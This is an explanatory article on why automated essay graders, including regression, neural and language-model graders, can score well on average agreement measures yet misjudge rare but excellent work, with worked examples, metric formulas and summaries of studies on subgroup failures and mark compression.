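# Why machine graders that are accurate on average can misjudge unusual but good work

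## How machine graders work and what an unusual but good answer is

Automated scoring is the use of computers to mark work that has no single correct wording, such as essays, proofs and short written explanations. It is most visible in large examinations. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) reports that Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor marks essays for the Pearson Test of English without a human marker, while the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to American graduate schools, uses a machine mark alongside a human one. A grader is any system that takes a piece of work and returns a mark or a verdict. Developers use human marks, which are marks given by trained people, both as the target when they build a grader and as the standard when they test it.

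Some machine graders agree with human markers about as closely as human markers agree with one another. But this agreement is measured across a whole set of essays, most of which are ordinary. A grader can therefore give a bad mark to a good but unusual essay with almost no effect on the overall agreement.

In an invented example, an examination asks fifteen-year-olds whether their town should close its main street to cars, and answers are marked from 1 to 6. Most pupils write four or five paragraphs that open with a position. One pupil writes the answer as a delivery driver's logbook, with eleven dated entries in short, plain sentences. The driver is furious about the closure at first, notes how long each round takes, loses a customer, gains two, and by the last entry has changed sides for reasons that the figures in the earlier entries support. The logbook has no thesis statement, but two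 experienced markers both give it a 6 because it answers the question and deals with the best objection to its own view. The machine's mark will depend on what sort of grader the examination uses.

### Three kinds of grader

The oldest method is regression on measured features of the text. Ellis Page, an education researcher at the University of Connecticut, described it in 1967 (Page, in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*). Teachers mark a sample of essays. Researchers guess which measurable features might go with high marks, and a program measures them. A regression then finds the weights that make the weighted sum of the features match the teachers' marks as closely as possible, and the program uses those weights to mark new essays. Page's first trial used 272 essays by American high-school pupils, at least four judges for each essay, and thirty features,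 including commas, spelling errors and average word length. Page called these features "proxes", meaning measurable approximations of what a human reader cares about, and later writers call them proxy features.

A regression grader therefore judges quality by whatever mixture of counts best reproduced past human marks. Page published the weights, so we can estimate the logbook's mark. In standard-deviation units, essay length had a weight of .32, variation in word length .30 and average word length .12. If the logbook is one standard deviation below average on each of these and average on the other twenty-seven counts, its predicted mark is 0.74 standard deviations below the mean. Page also noted that the programs largely ignored order and sequence. The logbook makes its argument through the order of its entries, but shuffling them would barely change its mark.

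Later regression systems measure more. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) describes e-rater, an eleven-feature system from Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company behind the GRE. Nine features concern writing quality, and two concern vocabulary, partly in comparison with other essays on the same question. ETS fits the weights to a random sample of test-takers' essays, after filtering out those that are off topic, thinly developed or of unsuitable length. These filters are sensible, but they could plausibly remove a logbook too, which would leave the grader with nothing like it to learn from.

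A neural network trained on marked essays does not use the list of counts. In *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of 17,307 argumentative essays, marked from 1 to 6, to train and test several such networks. The software cuts each essay into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A network that has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text converts the tokens into long lists of numbers, and a final layer converts those numbers into a mark. Training on 13,845 of the essays adjusts the network to bring its marks closer to the human ones. The researchers kept the version that did best on a second batch of 1,731 essays and tested it on a third batch of the same size.

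The network still learns its standard of quality from human marks, but through patterns that nobody chose or wrote down. Those marks are also very unevenly spread. In this collection, 6,280 essays have a 3 and only 156, under one per cent of the collection, have a 6. If few or none of those 156 are logbooks, the network extrapolates its mark for the driver's entries from whichever marked essays they resemble, perhaps diary-like essays by weaker writers. The standard networks in the study also read only the first 512 tokens, so they can entirely miss the point of a longer essay that makes it at the end.

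The newest approach needs no marked essays. In the set-up that *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested, a general language model receives the essay question, a rubric (the written marking criteria), the range of marks and the essay, and is told to return a number and a short explanation. A variant adds two example essays with their human marks. The standard of quality comes from the model's general training, steered by the wording of the rubric. Under the GRE rubric, for instance, a top essay "articulates a clear and insightful position". The logbook fails this criterion on a literal reading, because the driver never states a position as such, but clearly meets it on a generous one. A language model has one advantage over the other graders here, since fictional logbooks are rare among marked examination essays but common enough in the text on which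 such models train. Only testing can show whether this advantage affects the marks it gives.

Page's 1966 essay grader used 32 features on 276 essays. Testing companies then built larger feature-based systems, and ETS began using e-rater alongside human markers on the GRE in 2008. Neural graders followed in the 2010s, and language-model grading grew quickly after the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found three eligible studies from 2023 and 31 from the first eight months of 2025. Feature-based methods remained in use, and as of 2020 e-rater still used a form of linear regression, in part because people can see how much each feature contributes to a mark. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, an ensemble using linguistic features outperformed every neural network they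 trained.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose human markers gave three ordinary essays 3, 4 and 5, and the logbook 6. Grader A gives all four one mark too few. Grader B matches the human marks on the ordinary essays but gives the logbook two marks too few.

| | Marks given | Mean absolute error | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3, 4, 5, 6 | | | |
| Grader A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
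| Grader B | 3, 4, 5, 4 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the machine's mark and the human's, regardless of direction. Grader A is off by one mark on all four answers, so its mean absolute error is 1. Grader B is off by two marks on one of the four, so its mean absolute error is 0.5. Correlation (Pearson's r) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of marks rise and fall together along a straight line. Grader A's correlation is 1 because shifting every mark by the same amount keeps the marks on a straight line.

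Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the usual measure in essay scoring. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement that chance would produce, and negative for anything worse. The standard formula is

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{h,m}(h-m)^2\,O_{hm}}{\sum_{h,m}(h-m)^2\,E_{hm}}$$

where O counts the essays that got mark h from the human and mark m from the machine, and E holds the counts one would expect if each kept its own overall spread of marks but handed them out without regard to the essays. Squaring the gap between the marks makes a miss of two marks cost four times as much as a miss of one.

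Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, show that QWK reduces to one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared error expected if the marks were paired at random. For grader A, the squared errors sum to 4 and random pairing gives 14, so QWK is 1 − 4/14, or 0.71. For grader B, they also sum to 4, but random pairing gives only 8, so QWK is 1 − 4/8, or 0.50.

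So two graders with the same total squared error get quite different QWK scores, because their marks are spread differently. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) lists this sensitivity to how marks are distributed as a known weakness of QWK. Wang and colleagues regard QWK as less sensitive to skewed marks than simpler measures. Both views can be true, but QWK scores from different collections of essays are hard to compare. *Beyond Holistic Scores* adopts the convention that a QWK of 0.60 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and 0.80 or above is "almost perfect".

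The choice of measure also matters in real data. On one set of school essays marked from 1 to 6, Mathew and colleagues found that the language model Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.57 with a human marker but a QWK of only 0.30. Its average error was about one and a quarter marks, or a quarter of the scale. Two human markers reached a QWK of 0.72 with each other. None of the six models in the study had a QWK above 0.34 on any set of essays, though even the strongest of them, such as GPT-5 mini, are well behind the best models of late 2026. No single number represents language-model grading in general, since QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 across the 65 studies that Li and colleagues collected.

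### When the work changes

Developers build a grader on one mix of work, and schools then use it on another. This difference is called a distribution shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on how language software handles such shifts, distinguishes several forms by which part of the relation between an essay and its mark changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs, p(x), change, while the mark that any given essay would earn, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system that is trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. In essay marking, the shift usually comes from a new question. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) reports a strict test of this, in which a model trained on two essay questions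 marks essays from a collection that includes neither question. According to the same paper, few studies of language-model graders have rigorously tested transfer to new questions.

Label shift occurs when the share of essays earning each mark, p(y), changes but the kinds of essays that earn a given mark, p(x|y), stay the same. For example, a grader might be trained on a collection in which under one per cent of essays earned a 6, then used at a selective school where a fifth of the essays deserve one.

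Concept shift is a change in what earns a mark. The essays stay the same but p(y|x) changes, as when an examination board rewrites its rubric. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) trains graders on one set of rubrics and tests them on another, and some of its experimental settings separate the effect of new rubrics from the effect of new essays. Concept shift could matter a great deal for the logbook, since one board may welcome an argument in fictional form and another may forbid it.

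The last form is sub-population shift. The work is a mixture of subgroups, sets of cases that share some property, and their shares change from α₁, …, α_K to β₁, …, β_K while each subgroup stays as it was. Nobody need have labelled the subgroups. The thesis points out that text collections often mix dialects without their compilers' knowledge. Suppose word gets round that a logbook earned a 6, and next year one pupil in ten writes one. Logbooks go from almost nothing to a tenth of the pile, and an error that had been invisible in the average now shows. (The inputs as a whole have changed as well, so the forms overlap.)

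A single essay written as a logbook is not a distribution shift. Such essays may be equally rare among those used to build the grader, those used to test it and those in the examination itself. The distribution then stays the same, but the grader still has very few examples to learn from. Handling distribution shift and grading rare work well are related problems, but solving one may not solve the other.

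### Excellent work and unusual work

Work is unusual if its form, approach or content is rare among the examples that developers used to build or test a grader. Both usual and unusual work can be good or bad, which gives four cases. A false low is a mark well below what the work deserves, and a false high is a mark well above it.

| | Good | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A well-argued five-paragraph essay. False low if the grader seldom gives top marks. | A fluent five-paragraph essay with no real argument. False high if fluency carries the mark. |
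| **Unusual** | The driver's logbook. False low if the grader marks down an unfamiliar form. | One paragraph pasted in five times. False high if length carries the mark. |

The pasted paragraph is a real case. Wendler and Bridgeman report that an early version of e-rater overvalued such essays and that ETS later added flags to catch them. The bottom row also shows why a grader's overall accuracy on unusual work can mislead. If ninety out of a hundred unusual essays are weak, a grader that gives a low mark to anything unfamiliar will be right ninety times, and its ten mistakes will all be on good essays.

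An essay's excellence is judged against a marking standard, while its unusualness depends on the collection it is compared with. In a class where everyone writes fictional logbooks, the driver's entries would be ordinary, but they would be no better or worse. The two properties are related, though, because some readers count originality as part of quality. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani recount a 1961 study in which 53 readers from various professions sorted 300 student essays by merit, with no definition of merit. The readers fell into five schools of thought, one of which gave priority to "flavor", a category that covers style, originality, interest and sincerity.

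Much of the evidence about graders concerns the work that humans marked highest and lowest. Mathew and colleagues, for example, found that language models tended to give the highest-marked essays less than human markers did. The logbook deserves a 6, so this tendency could affect it too. But most 6s may well be conventional essays done very well, so the finding doesn't show whether a grader would mark the logbook down further for its form. A grader could also mark every conventional 6 correctly and still badly misjudge logbooks.

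Critics pointed out the same gap to Page in the 1960s, asking, in Page's paraphrase, "What about the fellow who is really different?" To answer them, Page had English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, including creativity, with eight ratings for each essay. The thirty counts predicted the creativity ratings about as well as they predicted the ratings for ideas (multiple correlations of .71 and .72), and Page attributed the remaining difficulty to disagreement among the teachers. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary differences in creativity but weak evidence about the really different writer, because one or two such essays among 256 would hardly change the correlation.

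Page's stronger reply was that originality is subjective, so an original student may do little worse with a computer than with an average human reader. Critics of automated scoring, as Wendler and Bridgeman summarise them, answer that machine graders have no way to recognise an unusual response that a human might mark very differently. In 2020, Beigman Klebanov and Madnani knew of no scoring system in operational use that specifically assessed originality. Settling the matter directly would require essays that readers have rated separately for quality and for how much they differ from the rest, with enough unusual essays scoring 6 to compare with conventional ones that got the same score.

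## Why a good average can hide a rare failure

Suppose a grader marks 1,000 essays from 1 to 6. On 980 ordinary essays its mean squared error against the human marks is 0.4, and its marks are right on average. The other 20 essays are unusual but good, like the driver's logbook, and the grader gives each of them three marks too few. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the human marks and the machine marks each have a variance of 1. The formula for QWK then reduces to

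$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_M^2+(\mu_H-\mu_M)^2}$$

where σ² stands for the variance and μ for the mean of the human (H) and machine (M) marks.

If the grader handled all 1,000 essays as well as it handles the ordinary ones, QWK would be 1 − 0.4/2, or 0.80. The 20 false lows raise the total squared error from 392 to 572, and the mean squared error to 0.572. They also lower the average machine mark by 0.06. QWK falls to 1 − 0.572/2.0036, or 0.71, and the correlation is 0.72. By the usual convention this is still "substantial" agreement, even though the grader fails on every unusual but good essay.

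People testing the grader would see only the 0.71, so they would not know that the score had fallen from 0.80. A grader with a mean squared error of 0.57 on every kind of essay would also score 0.71. Twenty such essays in 1,000 is a lot, and if there were only two, QWK would be 0.79.

Before using e-rater on the GRE, ETS judged it against a set of thresholds. The grader in the example meets every threshold that applies to the essays as a whole.

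| Check | ETS threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| QWK with human marks | at least 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Correlation with human marks | at least 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Shortfall from human–human agreement | at most 0.10 | 0.09, if two humans reach 0.80 |
| Standardised mean difference, all essays | at most 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Standardised mean difference, any subgroup | at most 0.10 | 3.0, if someone has labelled the 20 |

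The standardised mean difference is the gap between the average machine mark and the average human mark, divided by the standard deviation of the marks. A subgroup check would reveal the failure, with a difference thirty times the permitted size, but only if somebody had already put the 20 essays in their own group.

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 0.70, 0.10 and 0.15 thresholds are still widely used. The reasoning behind 0.70 is that a machine at that level accounts for about half the variance in the marks, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on the state's school tests, lists both QWK and exact agreement among its evaluation metrics.

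Casabianca and colleagues examined an alternative, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares the machine's mark with the "true score", the average that an essay would get from a great many human markers, and so removes the chance error in any one human's mark:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1-\frac{\text{mean squared error against the true score}}{\text{variance of the true scores}}$$

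If two human markers correlate at 0.80 in the example, the 20 false lows cut PRMSE from 0.75 to about 0.54, a much larger fall than the one in QWK. Casabianca and colleagues mention a real test question on which a grader had a QWK of 0.86 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. But PRMSE has no accepted threshold, and it requires several human marks for at least some of the essays. It is also still an average, so a value of 0.54 could equally come from moderate errors spread over all 1,000 essays.

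### Graders that rank alike and mark differently

Some of these measures can also miss common errors. Correlation, for example, cannot detect a grader that is equally harsh on everybody, as grader A showed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how large such shifts are in language-model graders. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, on its scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English school essays. Each model marked each essay three times.

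On the Brazilian essays, all twelve models had correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks differed much more. Llama 3.3 marked 30 points above the humans on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below, a gap of 219 points, even though their correlations were similar (0.50 and 0.53). ENEM marks are the sum of five criteria, each scored in steps of 40 points, so the two models differed by an average of more than one step per criterion.

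Trained human markers differ much less in severity than the models do. On the English essays, the two humans' average marks differed by about 1 per cent of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15 to 33 per cent. This comparison favours the humans, because eleven graders will usually spread more widely than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

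The consequences for pupils can be serious. With a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all the Brazilian essays passed on the human marks but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Shifting Nova Lite's marks to match the human marks on 100 sample essays cut these wrongful fails to 10 per cent but raised wrongful passes from 1 to 16 per cent.

Some of the findings need qualifying. The Brazilian human marks come from essay-correction websites that give no information about their markers, so the true zero point is uncertain, but this does not affect the 219-point spread between models. Rewording the English marking instructions changed which models were harshest. The set-up also left the models almost no room to reason before giving a mark, and stronger models have appeared since. Sunkavalli expected correcting for severity to change which models ranked best by QWK, but found no reliable evidence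 that it did.

A harsh grader takes as much from a conventional essay as from the logbook, so severity alone is not an error about unusual work. In the audit, Sunkavalli split the variance in the marks and found that 14 per cent came from particular models marking particular essays higher or lower than the model's severity and the essay's general standing would predict. The standard deviation of this part is about 59 points. If one model marks the logbook up and another marks it down, the disagreement is included in this part. If all twelve mark it down equally, the analysis treats the logbook as a weak essay, and only a comparison with human marks can reveal the mistake.

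Correcting a grader's overall severity does not remove such errors. When Sunkavalli rescaled each model's marks to fit the human ones, the models' typical error on new essays fell from 191 points to 154. Averaging repeated marks from the same model made its marks steadier but no closer to the human ones.

### Subgroups with a label

A testing organisation can divide the whole collection of essays into subgroups that it can identify. ETS evaluated e-rater on more than 750,000 GRE essays written between September 2006 and September 2007, each with two human marks. The essays answered 113 "issue" questions, which ask for a position on a topic, and 139 "argument" questions, which ask for a critique of someone else's reasoning.

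E-rater did very well overall. The standardised mean difference between its scores and human scores was 0.01 on issue essays and 0.02 on argument essays. On issue essays, its correlation with a human marker was on average 0.06 higher than the correlation between two humans.

The results looked worse when ETS broke them down by question and by group of test takers. For the version of e-rater that applied one formula to every question, the mean difference exceeded 0.15 on 4 of the 113 issue questions and 37 of the 139 argument questions. Among groups of test takers, most differences were small, with two exceptions: e-rater's marks for test takers in China were up to 0.60 standard deviations too high on issue essays, and its marks for African American test takers were up to 0.18 too low on argument essays. ETS responded by using e-rater only as a check on human marks.

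The near-zero overall difference is weaker evidence than it seems. A regression with an intercept reproduces the average human mark of the essays used to fit it, so its average error on similar new essays will be close to zero almost automatically. Any marks that are too high for one group must therefore be offset by marks that are too low for others.

A smaller ETS study, of about 3,000 essays of each type, examined the two exceptions. Issue essays from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human markers. The gap was much smaller for Taiwan, where test takers share a language with the mainland, and smaller for argument essays, which leave less room for ready-made text. The researchers suggested that coaching schools on the mainland were teaching candidates to memorise long, grammatical, all-purpose passages, which human markers penalised and e-rater did not. This explanation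 fits the pattern, but they did not test it directly.

E-rater gave African American test takers' argument essays an average mark of about 3.1, while human markers gave them about 3.3. Yet within every American gender and ethnic group in the study, e-rater's marks on argument essays generally correlated with a human marker's about as well as two human markers' did with each other. Correlation can miss this kind of error because a group's marks can be too low and still be in roughly the right order.

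*Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) considered whether the differences came from faults in e-rater, in the human marking or in both. Human markers appeared to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. In an invented example, a human might give an essay that misses the question at most a 2, however fluent it is. In a weighted sum, fluency can always make up for some of what is missing.

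Each new grader also needs its own group check, because the direction of the error can change. ETS researchers told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that older systems such as e-rater had sometimes given Asian students higher marks than human markers did, while a newer AI grader had treated Asian American students less favourably.

All these checks depend on information that a testing organisation happens to hold, such as country or ethnicity, and no examination board records whether a candidate wrote a logbook. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (Debelak and Ziegler, 2026) proposes a procedure for testing fairness that begins by dividing the essays into groups of interest. It demonstrates the procedure on a public collection of 12,976 essays that has no data on the writers' age or gender, so it compares essay topics instead, and finds signs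 of unfairness between them.

The average for a labelled subgroup can also hide rare failures. A gap of 0.18 standard deviations could mean that every essay in the group gets a slightly low mark, or that 6 per cent of the essays get marks three standard deviations too low and the rest get the right marks. The published averages for African American test takers are consistent with either possibility, and the two call for different remedies.

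### Subgroups nobody has labelled

Medical researchers have studied this problem more directly than essay researchers have. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used the name "hidden stratification" for what happens when one label covers several distinct kinds of case and a system does badly on one of them without anyone noticing. The label "lung cancer" covers several visibly different tumours, just as a mark of 6 covers both the polished five-paragraph essay and the logbook.

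Their clearest example concerns collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the system scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and only 0.77 for patients without one.

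About 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. The system did badly on untreated patients, who are in most danger and would gain most from detection.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways of finding such groups. In the first, schema completion, experts list the important kinds of case in advance and label the test set by kind. A radiologist did this for a hip-fracture system with a near-perfect AUC of 0.994. The system detected 98.1 per cent of fractures overall, but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones and 91.1 per cent of those in one uncommon location, the neck of the thigh bone. An examination board could likewise have readers tag test essays as letters, dialogues, diaries and so on. This approach can only cover kinds that the experts think of.

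In error auditing, a person reads through the system's mistakes and looks for a pattern. A radiologist found the chest drain problem this way, by noticing that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. ETS did something similar with essays that e-rater's filters had rejected as too long. Most were between 800 and 1,000 words, and human markers had given a 6 to 74 per cent of the argument essays in that range. ETS raised the limit from 800 words to 1,000. An audit doesn't need a list prepared beforehand, but the auditor has to recognise the pattern, which is difficult if only two or three logbooks are scattered among hundreds of ordinary errors.

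In the remaining method, a program sorts the cases into clusters that the system treats as similar, and a person then inspects the clusters with the highest error rates. For collapsed lungs, a simple clustering method produced a high-error cluster in which 17 per cent of patients had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84 per cent did. On a collection of bone X-rays, it hardly separated the known subgroups.

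The bone X-rays also show that rarity alone does not make a system fail. Only 11 per cent of the abnormal cases contained metal hardware, yet the system's AUC on them was 0.98, compared with 0.91 overall, because hardware is easy to see. Its lowest AUC, 0.76, was on degenerative joint disease, the most common of the three subgroups, which had subtle signs and unreliable labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that low numbers, subtle signs, poor labels and misleading clues such as the drain can all contribute to poor performance. Similarly, a grader might mark some rare kinds of essay well, so we could not conclude that it marks logbooks badly just because they are rare.

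Later work has made the automatic search more powerful. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used a general-purpose image model to describe each image as a list of numbers. They grouped images that had similar descriptions and got similar outputs from the medical system. The method needs correct answers only to measure each group's accuracy. On chest X-rays, it found subgroups with accuracy below 60 per cent, while most were around 90 per cent. Dividing the same X-rays by 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, revealed no such failures.

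On skin lesions, the method found a subgroup of 738 images on which accuracy was 5 per cent. Only 17 were malignant, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. The groups matched visible features such as colour and area far better than they matched patient demographics. If the same is true of essays, grouping them by writing style may reveal more than grouping them by the writers' demographics, but this would need to be tested.

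Other methods change how the search defines a group. *CB-SLICE* and *GH-ESD* both deal with images, but their ideas carry over to text. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours small, uniform groups over large, mixed ones because a broad group can contain several different failures. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts from a hypothesis about what causes the errors, scores how strongly each case fits it, and checks whether errors grow as the fit gets closer. For essays, one could score how far each departs from the usual form and check whether the gap between human and machine marks widens as that score rises. This uses mildly unusual essays as well as the few extreme ones. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for error groups in toxic comment detection. A person labels a limited number of examples as belonging to an error group, and the program uses those labels to choose which examples the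 person should label next.

Most of these searches work best on fairly large groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only clusters of more than 100 images. Bissoto and colleagues divided about 22,000 chest X-rays into 15 subgroups, or roughly 1,500 images each. Twenty logbooks in a pile of 1,000 essays would probably end up in a larger cluster of diaries, short essays or essays in plain language, and that cluster's average would hide the grader's errors on the logbooks.

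### Too few essays to test

Even with perfect labels, a test set may contain too few unusual essays to reveal a failure. Suppose 0.2 per cent of essays, or one in 500, are logbooks. A random test set of 500 essays has a 37 per cent chance (0.998⁵⁰⁰) of containing none, in which case the result doesn't measure how well the grader marks logbooks. The test batch of 1,731 essays that Wang and colleagues used would contain three or four on average. If a grader gave one of those a very low mark, the tester could hardly tell whether the grader had failed systematically or the human had given an odd mark.

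Marking a few cases correctly also proves little. Suppose a tester finds 20 good logbooks and the grader marks all of them correctly. If the grader misjudges a fraction p of such essays, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 14 per cent. So the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the grader misjudges fewer than about one good logbook in seven.

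To bring that limit down to 1 per cent, the tester would need about 300 good logbooks without a failure. If one essay in 500 is a logbook, this means collecting about 150,000 essays at random, and more if many of the logbooks are weak. ETS's 750,000 GRE essays would include about 1,500 essays of a kind this rare, which is plenty if someone could pick them out. But there would be only about six for each of the 252 questions.

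Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, prove a general version of this point. For a prediction rule h and a group g, let L(h | g) be the true average error on the group and Lₙ(h | g) the average error measured in a random sample of n cases, with each error scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With high probability, for all the rules and groups under consideration at once,

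$$|L(h\mid g)-L_n(h\mid g)| \le 9\sqrt{\frac{D}{\#_n(g)}}$$

Here #ₙ(g) is the number of sampled cases that belong to the group, and D grows with the variety of rules and groups considered and with the confidence required. The constants are too loose to give useful figures for 20 essays, but the bound still shows that halving the uncertainty about logbooks takes about four times as many logbooks, and that adding ordinary essays to the test barely helps. Searching more groups raises D because a tester who examines hundreds of them will find some that look bad by luck, so the tester needs to confirm a suspicious group on fresh essays. Bissoto and colleagues took this precaution by forming their groups on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another.

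A tester needs far fewer essays to detect a change that affects every essay. Sunkavalli compared successive versions of language-model graders and found that re-marking the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes in severity, including a drop of 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Re-marking those essays would not detect a change confined to logbooks unless some of them were logbooks. A board looking for a particular kind of unusual work can avoid the long random search by collecting or commissioning examples and having experienced readers mark them.

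Studies of language-model grading have rarely included even modest samples of subgroups. In *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, Alghamdi and Alghizzi (2026) reviewed 52 studies using language models to assess second-language learners. Only nine analysed subgroups, and three of those looked at styles of discourse, the category closest to unusual form. The median subgroup had 34 people. If a grader made no serious errors on 34 essays, its true failure rate on that kind of essay could still be as high as 8 per cent. Alghamdi and Alghizzi therefore warn against treating these studies' non-significant results as evidence of fairness.

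## Why machine marks crowd towards the middle

Many machine graders give strong work lower marks than human markers do and weak work higher marks, so the machine's marks spread less widely than the human marks. This error, called compression, shows up even in small tests and is much more common than failures on rare kinds of work, which are hard to detect. Some compression is a mathematical consequence of training a grader on human marks.

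### How minimising squared error narrows the marks

Regression graders, and many neural ones, learn by minimising the average squared difference between their marks and the human marks. Let Y be the human mark for an essay, x the information that the grader extracts from the text, and c the mark that the grader gives. Across all essays with the same x, the mean squared error is

$$E[(Y-c)^2\mid x]=\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x)+\big(E[Y\mid x]-c\big)^2$$

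The first term on the right is the variation in human marks among essays that look identical to the grader, and no choice of c can reduce it. The second term is zero when c equals E[Y | x], the average human mark for such essays, so that average is the best prediction.

Expected marks vary less than actual marks, because averaging removes the variation among essays with the same x:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid x])+E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x)]$$

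R² is the share of the variance in human marks that the predictions account for. The best predictions have R² times the variance of the human marks and R times their standard deviation.

Take a set of essays whose human marks have a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 10, and a grader with an R² of 0.64. The machine marks then have a variance of 64 and a standard deviation of 8. If human and machine marks are linearly related, the average prediction for essays with human mark y is

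$$E[\hat{y}\mid Y=y]=\mu+R^2\,(y-\mu)$$

On average, the grader gives 74.8 (62 + 0.64 × 20) to essays that humans marked at 82, and 49.2 to essays that humans marked at 42. An essay's distance from the mean shrinks, on average, more than the overall spread does (to 0.64 of its size in the human marks, against 0.8) because the grader also puts some essays in the wrong order.

This grader is unbiased in the sense that the essays it marks at 74.8 have human marks that average 74.8. The shortfall appears only when we group essays by their human mark, as with those that humans marked at 82. A school can therefore take each machine mark as a fair estimate, even though pupils who write the best essays should expect to lose about seven marks.

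Rounding can worsen this crowding on a short scale. Suppose that, based on the features a grader measures, the driver's logbook has a 40 per cent chance of a 6, a 40 per cent chance of a 5 and a 20 per cent chance of a 4. The expected mark is 5.2, which rounds to 5. The grader gives a 6 only if the expected mark is at least 5.5, which requires at least an even chance of a 6. Few essays will meet this condition in a collection where under one per cent earned a 6.

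The better a grader predicts human marks, the less it compresses them. At an R² of 0.5, roughly what the usual 0.70 threshold implies, an 82 becomes a 72, while at 0.9 it becomes an 80.

### Three language models and 761 assignments

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, measured compression in the marks given by language models that had not been trained on the human marks. They collected 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge (133), Manchester Metropolitan (456) and Nottingham (172). Staff had already marked these from 0 to 100 for the students' degrees. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash marked them all without seeing any marked examples.

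The researchers wrote 27 prompts by combining three choices:

- **Rubric:** none, a short summary of the grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric.
- **Grade distribution:** no information, the usual share of each grade, or those shares plus a warning that language models tend to crowd marks into the middle.
- **Method:** give a mark directly, judge each criterion first, or choose a degree class first and then a mark within it.

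Each model marked 153 of the assignments under every prompt. For each model, the researchers chose the prompt with the lowest root-mean-square error (RMSE) and tested it on the other 608 assignments. All three chosen prompts included the usual share of each grade but not the full rubric.

Every model compressed the marks at every university. The standard deviation of the machine marks was 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human marks. A line predicting machine marks from human marks had a slope of 0.30 for Claude, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.25 for GPT. Two assignments ten marks apart on the human scale were therefore, on average, only about three marks apart on the machine's.

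The errors were small near the middle of the scale and very large at both ends.

| Human mark | Average machine mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (First class) | −11.9 |

A First is the top class of British degree, and the class below it starts at 60. Losing 11.9 marks would move most First-class work down to that class.

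Two of the models did worse at Nottingham than a grader that gave every assignment the average mark. Human marks there had a standard deviation of 7.0, so such a grader would have had an RMSE of 7.0. Gemini's RMSE was 6.7, but Claude's and GPT's were each 7.6, partly because both also graded about three marks too low overall.

Compression doesn't explain all the errors. The models' combined mark was off by 3.1 marks more at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. Manchester had more work at the extremes, but the different mix of grades accounted for only 0.4 of those 3.1 marks. The models were less accurate on Manchester's assignments even within the same grade bands, and the study could not establish why.

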